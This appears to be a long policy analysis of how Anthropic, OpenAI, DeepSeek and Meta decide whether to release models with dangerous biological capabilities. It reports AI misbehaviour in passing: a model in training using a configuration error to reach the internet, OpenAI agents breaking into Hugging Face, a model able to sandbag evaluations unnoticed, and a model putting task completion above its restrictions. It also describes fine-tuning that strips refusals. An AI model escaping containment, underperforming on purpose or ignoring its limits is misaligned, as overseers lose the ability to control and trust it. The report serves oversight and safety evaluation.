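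Nobody has measured how much research the block delayed. Anthropic's own scientists could work around it. *Claude accelerates protein design* describes results the company got by combining Mythos and Opus models while its most capable model was still closed to outsiders for this kind of work. Anthropic later set up a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biological safeguards. IntuitionLabs described the program as invitation-only. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, researchers can apply to the program for advanced capabilities, but the company limits the newer model to vetted organizations.

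### Eleven months without classifiers for contractors

Anthropic's case for releasing Opus 4 and its successors depended on the classifiers being on. On 14 August 2026, the company disclosed in its Risk Report that, since the day it introduced the classifiers, they had been off for one large group of users.

These users were contractors who talk to Claude models and rate the answers so that Anthropic can improve the models. The Next Web reports that the biological classifiers did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, when about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A software setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the records of what the classifiers would have blocked, so nobody reviewing flagged conversations could have noticed the gap. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.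 The outside vendors that hired them often had no screening that would have stopped even a CB-1 attacker.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during the period for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and most of the rest came from red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 in full, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of the conversations could have had a harmful use. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

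That conclusion is plausible, since most of the conversations were short and most contractors had ordinary work to do, but it relies heavily on Sonnet 5. No person would have read a well-disguised conversation that the model failed to flag, and Anthropic expects capable attackers to disguise what they are doing.

A second problem with the contractor platforms was that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

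In February, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low. It has since corrected that rating to low, because the earlier analysis did not consider the contractor platforms. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, calls the change a "quiet retroactive downgrade". Anthropic said the discovery implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

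Anthropic had tested how well the classifiers worked when they were running, but for eleven months it did not check whether they were running everywhere. Boeing's failed sensor alert on the 737 MAX was a similar fault. In both cases, people relied on a safeguard that existed on paper, believing that it worked. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its failure, which outsiders could hardly have found. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable, which may mean that rivals have no such gaps or that they have not looked for them.

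### Attempts at misuse on the older models

In September 2026, Anthropic described the scientists whose suspected weapons-related research it had blocked. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks and biological misuse. In one of the biological cases, someone sought help making a virus more harmful, according to WDBO.

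All the biological cases involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models in any area, apart from one case in which someone illicitly used a model's answers to train another model. This is mildly encouraging about the new safeguards, but Fable 5 had been public for less than three months when the period ended, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects. The cases also show that people with dangerous projects can still turn to weaker models. Because blocked biology requests to Fable 5 go to an Opus model, that model's older classifiers remain an important part of the gate.

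### The 5.1 decision and the missing outside verdict

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in the same way in September 2026, and its *Made with Fable 5.1* confirms that Mythos 5.1 is available only through trusted access. The company reached the same conclusion on both thresholds as for Mythos 5 and applied the same expanded biological safeguards.

Outside reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 had probably not crossed CB-2, but found the evidence thin. The decision depended mostly on the opinions of a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten. Only three assessed how much the model could help with chemical weapons. With so few people, one unusually strict or lenient expert can change the result. Anthropic could recruit more experts, but not many with the rarest skills, because CB-2 concerns knowledge that few people have.

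The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had underestimated the model in the RNA test by giving it too small a budget. The model could use a million tokens (words or parts of words), which cost about $50 at the public price. The people it was compared with had two or three hours, and such specialists earn $150 to $250 an hour. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources.

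Anthropic's results for Mythos 5 support this suspicion. The model improved on most measures when the company gave it eight scored reports from earlier attempts, a 24-hour limit and two million tokens. A fixed budget makes successive models easier to compare, but a state weapons programme would spend more than $50. The test would be more informative if Anthropic published scores for several budgets, so that readers could see whether performance was still rising at the highest one.

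The most serious complaint was that no independent party had assessed Anthropic's conclusion about biological risk. Deloitte supplied red-teamers for the tests of Mythos 5, SecureBio helped write questions and Dyno graded answers, but Anthropic alone decided what the evidence meant. For other risks from Mythos 5.1, such as the model acting on its own, the company gave outside assessors a near-final version to review. It disclosed no such review for biology, where it was least sure of its answer and relied most on judgment.

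An outside assessor could read the unpublished results, question the staff and publish its own conclusion without repeating the experiments or revealing dangerous details. SecureBio has described this approach in a report on one of Anthropic's Risk Reports, and the reviewers want Anthropic to use it for every major release.

Anthropic's policy moves toward outside review without requiring it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi notes that the company promises to "work towards a practice of" seeking public outside reviews of its Risk Reports, which it issues every three to six months. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, can request such a review but did not do so for the August report, in which Anthropic disclosed the contractor gap.

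## OpenAI's biological gate

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides whether to release a dangerous model. An internal committee reviews the evidence but cannot block the release. The Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025, sets out the steps before the decision.

### From test scores to a decision

The procedure applies to every leading model that OpenAI plans to offer to outsiders. It also applies to major changes to an older model, such as letting customers retrain it or publishing its weights, if existing safeguards might no longer cover the risk. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the procedure applies in unclear cases.

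Testers first run automated evaluations. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. Testers use a helpful-only version of the model at its most capable settings, with the best software tools available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because someone may later find a better way to use the model.

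| Step | What it involves | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Report | Test scores, and anything that affects how to read them | Required before release |
| Safeguards Report | How severe harm could happen, how well the protections work, and what risk remains | Required before a High model goes to outsiders |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges the model's abilities and the safeguards, or asks for more evidence | Advice |
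| Company leadership | Accepts or rejects the advice and decides on release | Final, unless the board steps in |
| Board's Safety and Security Committee | Can review decisions and demand reports | The board may reverse a decision |

If the automated scores are hard to interpret, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red teaming or a trial in a real laboratory. If no score crosses its threshold, the group may conclude that the model is below High and recommend nothing further.

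The group has little independence. Company leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair, whose decisions are final within the group. The leaders can also make decisions without the group. The board is the only body in the procedure that can overrule the chief executive, but it does not have to approve a release in advance. However, any OpenAI employee can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so a chief executive who ignored the advice would probably have to explain this to staff.

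In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team and divided responsibility for cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control among other units, according to *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026). Biological testing may not have suffered, since specialists can do the same work in another unit, but the split makes it harder to tell who is responsible for the evidence as a whole.

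### What a High rating requires

Before outsiders can use a model rated High in biology, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To show that its safeguards are sufficient, the company can argue that users cannot get the dangerous help, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much harm, or that the people with access can be trusted.

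Staff must choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. The framework suggests measures, such as how much effort red-teamers need to break through and how quickly the company fixes a known weakness, but it gives no figures for them. When OpenAI announced this version, it promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, found the new structure more sensible than the old one but objected that the company had stated no level of assurance, so the document was not much of a commitment. That criticism still holds, because two chief executives could read the same Safeguards Report, reach opposite decisions and both claim to have followed the framework. The company also reserves the right to lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparable model without similar safeguards.

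A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers much smaller disasters, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In it, OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. The company also promises to record the conditions under which its reasons for a release might no longer hold, which would help staff decide when to reconsider the release. The document gives no figure for acceptable biological risk either.

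### The High rating, from ChatGPT agent to GPT-6 Astra

In April 2025 OpenAI said that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe biological risks, even without safeguards. Three months later it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for users, and treated it as High in biology as a precaution. It did the same with GPT-5 in August. OpenAI has since said it made such classifications because it could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, the same reason Anthropic gave for Claude Opus 4.

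By October 2026 OpenAI also had test scores above its thresholds. That month it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biologists with the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra, its main model at the time. OpenAI did no extra training and changed only what the new model would answer and who could use it, so any difference between the two models' scores on a question set mostly reflects how often each refuses.

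Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of a set of questions about biological risk, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. When testers took each model's most frequent answer from 32 attempts and gave no credit for refusals, Astra scored 63.3% and Rosalind 78.3%, both below the indicative threshold of 80%. OpenAI then counted every refusal by Rosalind as correct, which raised Rosalind's score to 85%.

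This adjustment probably overstates the model's knowledge, because the model may not have known every answer it refused to give. But that error risks an unnecessary flag rather than a missed one. With the adjustment, Rosalind crossed the High threshold on three of four evaluations, and OpenAI kept the rating. The framework doesn't set a number of thresholds that a model must cross, because the advisory group weighs all the evidence together.

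On the day it released Rosalind, OpenAI corrected a biology score in the system card for GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that also helped test Anthropic's models, had run the test with web search on, while the models used for comparison had worked without it. The correction lowered the score from 61.6% to 59.2%. This was unlikely to affect the rating, but the correction came eight weeks after the model's release.

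### Why GPT-6.2 stayed below Critical

In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter version, GPT-6.2 Sol. It rated both High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of biological evaluations for the High and Critical thresholds. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, scores were slightly lower than earlier models' on the High set and slightly higher on the Critical set. He thought the models probably didn't deserve a Critical rating, but he was not confident.

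A model can reach OpenAI's Critical rating in biology either by helping an expert create a new threat or by completing the laboratory work without human help. Several of OpenAI's newer tests are relevant to these abilities, and *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of those tests.

For the second route, the research company Sequitur gave GPT-6.2 Astra a simulated laboratory and asked it to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, work that would have taken weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no human guidance once a run had started. This task comes close to the wording of the threshold. But OpenAI called the test exploratory and had not yet decided what result would be worrying, so no score could have triggered a Critical rating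 by itself.

Two other exploratory tests measured scientific judgment. In one, the model read descriptions of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics and estimated how likely each was to support a given hypothesis. In the other, it had to invent new prediction methods in computational biology, which graders scored separately for accuracy and novelty. Both are reasonable ways to look for abilities that might help an expert find something new. But they measure general research skill, which could improve a lot before a model enabled anyone to make a weapon.

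Two leading experts in pandemic science provided the most direct evidence on new threats, using a version of the model without safeguards. They tried to draw out sensitive, unpublished ideas and concluded that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. Anthropic's reviewers had found a similar weakness in Mythos 5.

This result is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the model reaches the Critical threshold. OpenAI told the two experts to use short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. The threshold concerns what an expert could do with the model, and an expert would supply their own ideas and ask the model to improve them. A fairer test would have let the two experts use everything they knew. OpenAI may have hesitated to run that test because the result could be dangerous. It already held this exercise under tight security and kept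 the details within the testing group.

A low score also means less if the model might have held back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to do so, and the result is not evidence that any model did it unprompted on a biology test. But GPT-6.2 Astra recognized more often than its predecessor that it was being tested. If OpenAI suspects that a model is underperforming, the Preparedness Framework tells testers to find a way around the problem or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's abilities. Counting refusals as correct answers does this for open refusals, but it would miss deliberate wrong answers.

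OpenAI's handling of cybersecurity gives some idea of what a Critical rating in biology would lead to. On 18 August 2026 the company said that GPT-6 Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of trial-and-error training while it strengthened its safeguards. On 3 September it released the model, rated Critical, with stronger protections. The halt in development that a Critical rating calls for can evidently be short. The same speed would be harder to justify in biology, because a biological threat would be harder to contain than a software flaw, which its maker can patch.

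### What SecureBio found before the release

SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, sent OpenAI its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. It tested one version with no biological safeguards, one with the classifiers switched off, and others with the full protections that users would get. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in biological ability, with no distinct jump.

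SecureBio's most important finding was that, with the classifiers off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused test requests to help get around the screening meant to catch dangerous DNA orders. GPT-6 Astra had often refused such requests under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full safeguards had refused them all from the start.

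A test of the finished product alone would therefore not have revealed the fault. The fault mattered because two layers of protection are much stronger than one if they fail on different requests. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's own refusals stop 90% of dangerous requests and its classifiers stop 95%. If the failures are unrelated, one dangerous request in 200 gets past both. If the model stops refusing, one in 20 gets through, and nobody notices as long as the classifiers catch every dangerous request in the test.

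SecureBio publishes its own report, so outsiders don't have to rely on OpenAI's summary of the findings. But under its framework, OpenAI promises outside evaluation only if it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. SecureBio received the updated versions on 6 November, which left it only a week to test them and finish its report.

### GPT-Rosalind and trusted access

A model that refuses dangerous requests also refuses some questions biologists need to ask. To address this, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026, with customers including the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. In September, OpenAI made it available to eligible organizations worldwide.

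An organization must show that it has a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use for the model, proper governance, and control over who uses the model. OpenAI also verifies the identity of private organizations and runs compliance checks on them. Government bodies apply by a separate route, which is limited to approved work on biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence. Customers must restrict the model to authorized users, and a qualified person must review its output before it informs an experiment, a publication or a major decision. The model still refuses to help make biological weapons.

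OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, published in May, argued that the people who prevent, detect and respond to biological threats need tools as powerful as the threats. OpenAI therefore extended access to vetted developers and US government partners. This is a good argument for giving defenders better models, and trusted access is a more cautious way to do so than loosening safeguards for everyone.

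The benefits are hard to judge from OpenAI's results. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 49.6% on a test of medicinal chemistry, up from 28.9% for the previous version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, and 61.3% on tasks set by working scientists, up from 44.0%. But these results compare two generations of model, so they don't show how much a vetted laboratory gets from Rosalind that it couldn't get from the public GPT-6 Astra. GPT-Rosalind-6 also refused more of the questions about biological risk than GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which refused only 1.8%.

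Vetting organizations leaves a risk that no question set can measure. A scientist in an approved laboratory who turns to weapons work is an authorized user with a plausible reason for almost any question. A thief with that scientist's password would look the same to OpenAI. Human review of the output guards against mistakes more than against deliberate misuse, because someone misusing the model would have no reason to submit the output for review. The Preparedness Framework suggests only one way to check that trusted access works as a safeguard, which is to widen access gradually and watch carefully for abuse. This can reveal a problem only after someone has misused the model.

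### The three-stage review of November 2026

According to an account OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public.

The change followed two containment failures. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI now trains its leading models without a live internet connection. Once employees start using a model, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's code, so OpenAI then relies more on the model's own behaviour and on real-time monitoring.

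Any research task in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the work is safe enough. A system called Control Room can stop such a task within 35 seconds. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains that if Control Room fails, it blocks all requests to the models it covers until it is working again. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system.

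Blocking requests when a control fails would have helped with the kind of fault that left Anthropic's contractors without biological classifiers. But Control Room covers OpenAI's research systems, where the main worry is what a model might do on its own. A user who asks a released model for help with a pathogen still faces only refusals, classifiers and account checks.

The 35 seconds is a precise, testable figure for how quickly OpenAI can stop a model. Neither IT之家 nor The Insider reports a comparable figure for the reviews, such as a score a model must reach, or a failure rate its safeguards must stay below, before it can advance. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, called full safety cases an aspiration and said the company was still working on a framework for them. The existing biology thresholds can't substitute for a review standard, because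 GPT-6.2 Astra was already High and another score above that threshold wouldn't show whether its safeguards were good enough.

OpenAI has also given four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, deep access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They will study whether models behave as intended and whether monitoring would catch one that didn't. None of the four is assigned to study biological misuse.

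## Open weights: deciding on a release that cannot be recalled

OpenAI cannot recall gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that it released on 5 August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain the models to bypass their refusals or to do harm, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access.

Taking down a model's weights after release achieves little because, as with a published virology paper, nobody can take back the copies others have already made. The distributor of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 eventually removed it after people found that it could produce child sexual abuse material, but copies kept circulating, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

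When an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra failed to refuse some dangerous requests, OpenAI could rely on its classifiers and replace the faulty version. It could have done neither if the weights had been published, so the developer of an open-weight model has to assess the model in any form that other people might modify it into. RAND, a US research organization, found in 2026 that the safeguards built into open-weight models do not reliably persist after release.

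### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss and tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the larger of the two models, which means training it further for a particular purpose. OpenAI first removed the model's refusals, with little effect on its general ability. It then trained the model on biological tasks and on using a web browser, because browsing had improved the biology scores of earlier models. OpenAI did not release the resulting model.

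The researchers considered an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialist data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing time, but couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI used its own training tools, which are probably better than those of most attackers.

Earlier developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the published version refused dangerous requests, but refusal rates can be misleading. In one of OpenAI's tests, a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the published gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored higher than the experts' baseline of about 20%. The published version would have easily passed a gate that counted only refusals.

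Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with three open-weight models from Chinese developers and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in biology. They used a version of o3 without refusals.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that is rarely written down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
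| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long-form questions about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Explaining why an experiment failed, using unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

SecureBio ran four more question sets. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 percentage points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. The other two open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out too late for SecureBio to include.

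OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after this training. OpenAI also judged that releasing it would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing model came close to the retrained version.

Both conclusions were reasonable on this evidence, but the first left less room for error than it might seem. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High only 19 days before it released gpt-oss, and some of the retrained model's scores were close to o3's. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the steps that matter in an attack, and some results had margins of error several points wide.

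The test also covered only the methods that OpenAI had in 2025. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated the model: they had little training data, used simple software tools, and didn't try to restore the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training. Attackers can work on all three for as long as copies exist, including with techniques that nobody has invented yet. If a hosted model barely passes its tests, its developer can retest it and withdraw it when better techniques appear. An open-weight model can't be recalled, so it has to pass by a wide enough margin to remain safe against those techniques.

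Filtering the training data might provide such a margin, because a model can't reveal what it never learned. OpenAI roughly halved the material from several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as a similar one trained without that reduction. This filtering was mild, and removing the material entirely might work better. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, describes Evo 2, a DNA model whose training data excluded viruses known to infect people. Other researchers later gave it a modest version of an ability that the filter was meant to prevent. The review concludes that filtering isn't enough by itself.

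METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed OpenAI's method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI did not adopt three that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. It published the advice it rejected, so readers can see where the reviewers wanted a stricter test. But the reviewers commented on how OpenAI measured the risk and could not hold back the release.

### When similar models are already public

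OpenAI's second conclusion relies on the marginal-risk argument, which holds that a developer should ask how much a release adds to the existing danger. On this view, if an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives everyone else of its benefits.

The argument is sound if the existing model is as dangerous after modification as the new one, is as easy to run, and can no longer be recalled. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 mostly meet these conditions. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not the other two models, so it probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add to the existing risk.

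The comparison with o3 is different because OpenAI controls access to o3, so attackers can't use it freely. OpenAI used o3 without refusals to represent what someone might get by tricking a hosted model, but that person could lose access at any time. The comparison helps to show whether gpt-oss reached High, but it provides little evidence about whether releasing gpt-oss gave attackers something new.

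Models with the same test scores can also differ in who can use them. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single high-end graphics processor, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, as much as many laptops have. If a rival model with the same scores needed a room full of servers, gpt-oss would give far more people the same ability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they judged the added risk by scores alone, and that models could also differ in ease of use or in how often they invent answers.

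Developers can point to a lot of biological software that is already public. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. The survey examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. But many such tools are of little use to someone without training, and a general model that can explain them, choose between them and run them could help that person a good deal, even if it contains no information that isn't in one of the tools. A developer would miss this if it compared its model with each tool separately.

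Even when every comparison is fair, a series of releases can add up to a large risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each new open-weight model raises the yearly chance of a serious biological attack by a tenth. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what is already available, but after eight releases the chance has more than doubled. Small updates to a single model can add up in the same way, but here the releases come from different companies, each using the previous company's model as the baseline for comparison.

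Wallace and colleagues also advise developers to consider absolute risk, because a series of open releases could reach High or Critical without any single release clearly increasing the risk. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss by testing whether the retrained model reached High, a threshold that compares a model with the tools available in 2021. The two tests agreed, so the company didn't have to say which would decide the release if they disagreed.

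The decision is harder when a model is above High and similar models are already public. The marginal-risk argument would then be correct about what attackers can do today. But it would also justify releasing every later model that is only slightly better than the public ones, and each rival's release would become a reason for the next. A developer that wants to avoid this needs a limit that doesn't move when somebody else publishes a more dangerous model. With such a limit, it will sometimes withhold a model whose release would have made no difference.

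### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for its open-weight models, published a summary of its risk policy in December 2026. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) had given the company one of three failing grades for safety. The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* had earlier reported that DeepSeek tested its models for severe risks internally, but that Chinese developers did not publish such results.

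IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, an article from a Chinese technology news site, sets out the policy's three levels.

| Level | The model's ability | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may offer the model as a service and publish the weights |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the world's best | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and explicit approval before any release. Before publishing the weights, DeepSeek must also test the model without guardrails and consider releasing it in stages |
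| L3 | Equal to or above the world's best | Red-line analysis. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless it can show, and has recorded internally, that the remaining risk is far enough below the red line |

A red line is a level of harm the developer considers unacceptable. At L3, the burden of proof is on those who want to publish, which suits an irreversible decision. Testing without guardrails is also the right test for L2, because anyone who runs the weights can leave out the filters DeepSeek applies to its own service. A staged release could mean offering the model as a hosted service for some months and publishing the weights only if no serious misuse appears.

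But the levels depend on how a model ranks against others. L1 turns the marginal-risk argument into a rule, since DeepSeek can release any model weaker than the best open-weight model, whatever its capabilities. If another company published a model that could help people make weapons, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker one without a red-line analysis. The three levels, as IT之家 describes them, don't require that analysis, though DeepSeek might still choose to do it.

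The boundary between L2 and L3 has a different flaw. The world's best models are mostly closed, so an American company can move the boundary by releasing a stronger hosted model. A DeepSeek model at L3 would then drop to L2 without having become any safer. Even the marginal-risk argument doesn't support that drop, because attackers can't download the stronger model.

IT之家 mentions no figure for the safety margin at L3 and no duty to publish the analysis. DeepSeek could set a strict margin or a trivial one, and outsiders would see only whether it released the weights.

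Withholding weights doesn't prove that a safety gate is working. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship model without weights in 2026, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. China's commerce ministry had proposed banning the export of AI tools for such attacks, and possibly restricting "world-leading" language models. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their best models closed. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* attributes an earlier decision by Alibaba to business strategy.

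DeepSeek's choices matter well beyond China. Transpacifica notes that Chinese companies supply practically all of the world's up-to-date open-weight language models. A few Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, therefore set the benchmark that separates L1 from L2.

### Meta's separate tests for each kind of release

Meta, which has published both open and closed models, ties its tests to the way it plans to release a model. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2026, distinguishes five kinds of deployment:

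- internal, for Meta's own staff
- limited, for a small set of vetted outsiders
- controlled, for a small percentage of a product's users
- closed, for everyone who uses Meta's products, but without the weights
- open, with the weights

For a closed release, Meta assumes that attackers can send the model requests and try to trick it. For an open release, Meta also assumes that they can retrain the model. It tries to estimate the model's greatest possible ability by training it in the dangerous field, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A model that passes the assessment for a closed release can therefore fail the one for an open release. If Meta later decides to publish the weights of a closed model, it has to update its published risk report.

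Meta rates a model by whether it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, such as a small group with little skill succeeding at complex biological work. The framework includes only catastrophes that people couldn't cause using existing tools other than general-purpose AI. Another company's open-weight model therefore doesn't remove a danger from Meta's list, whereas it can move a model out of DeepSeek's stricter levels. Meta does compare each model with similar ones from other developers, but doesn't say how much a reassuring comparison can affect the final decision.

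Meta relaxed its rule for high-risk models in 2026. Under the 2025 version, it would not release them, but now it may do so if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. As an example of what it would accept for biological weapons, Meta describes a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical attacks. Few developers publish such measurable criteria, but 40% is low when a single persistent attacker could cause the harm.

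These figures are even less informative for an open release, because attackers could retrain the model to stop refusing. Meta says safeguards must withstand the attackers it expects for each kind of release. If it applies that rule strictly, it can't publish the weights of a high-risk biological model until somebody invents safeguards that survive retraining. But its framework doesn't prohibit such a release outright, and leaves the decision to the company's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk.

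### What a closed model can't offer

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to send patient records to another company. OpenAI argues that this could matter most for health care in poorer countries, where cost and privacy limit what people can use. Its larger gpt-oss model did nearly as well as o3 on a test of realistic health conversations. RAND considers open-weight models central to AI research, partly because organizations can use them without depending on an outside provider.

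These users benefit from the fact that nobody can withdraw the model. When Anthropic blocked most biology questions in Claude Fable 5, students and researchers had to wait for the company to change its classifier. A laboratory with its own copy of a model can keep working whatever the developer decides and repeat an old analysis with the same version.

Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims. Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, tested DeepSeek's version 4.1 and found that it approached or matched leading closed models in several areas of safety, though it sometimes prioritized finishing a task over following its restrictions. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, says in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that researchers can examine open-weight models more thoroughly than closed ones. Anyone with enough computing power could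 also repeat OpenAI's worst-case test on gpt-oss. This scrutiny helps with the next model, but it comes too late to prevent the release of a dangerous one. A developer can get much of the same benefit earlier by giving independent testers the weights before publishing them.

Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, points out that an attacker with a model's instructions for making a weapon would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, and release it. Chan and colleagues describe a randomized trial with 153 people in which the language models of mid-2025 did not significantly help novices complete laboratory tasks. In another study, novices with such models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, but the tasks were done entirely at a computer. These practical barriers are a good reason not to treat every capable open-weight model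 as a disaster, but they are less reassuring when a model helps people who already have a laboratory and know how to use it.

Most of the benefits of open weights don't require the most dangerous biological abilities. A clinic that wants private medical advice or a company that wants to adapt a model to its own software can use one that is well below High. Biologists lose more when a developer withholds the weights of a stronger model, and vetted access to a hosted version makes up for only part of that loss, since they can't modify the model or keep it. Still, a developer that withholds the weights can publish them a year later, once better tests or safeguards exist.

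## Government review: the US order of June 2026, the suspension of Claude Fable 5, and EU law

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek each judge their own models, but in June 2026 the US government began to take part. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to show officials their most capable models before release. Ten days later, his administration placed Claude Fable 5 under export controls, which restrict what technology may go to foreigners, and Anthropic switched the model off worldwide.

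### What the June order set up

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mostly about defending computer networks. One section, on new AI models, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

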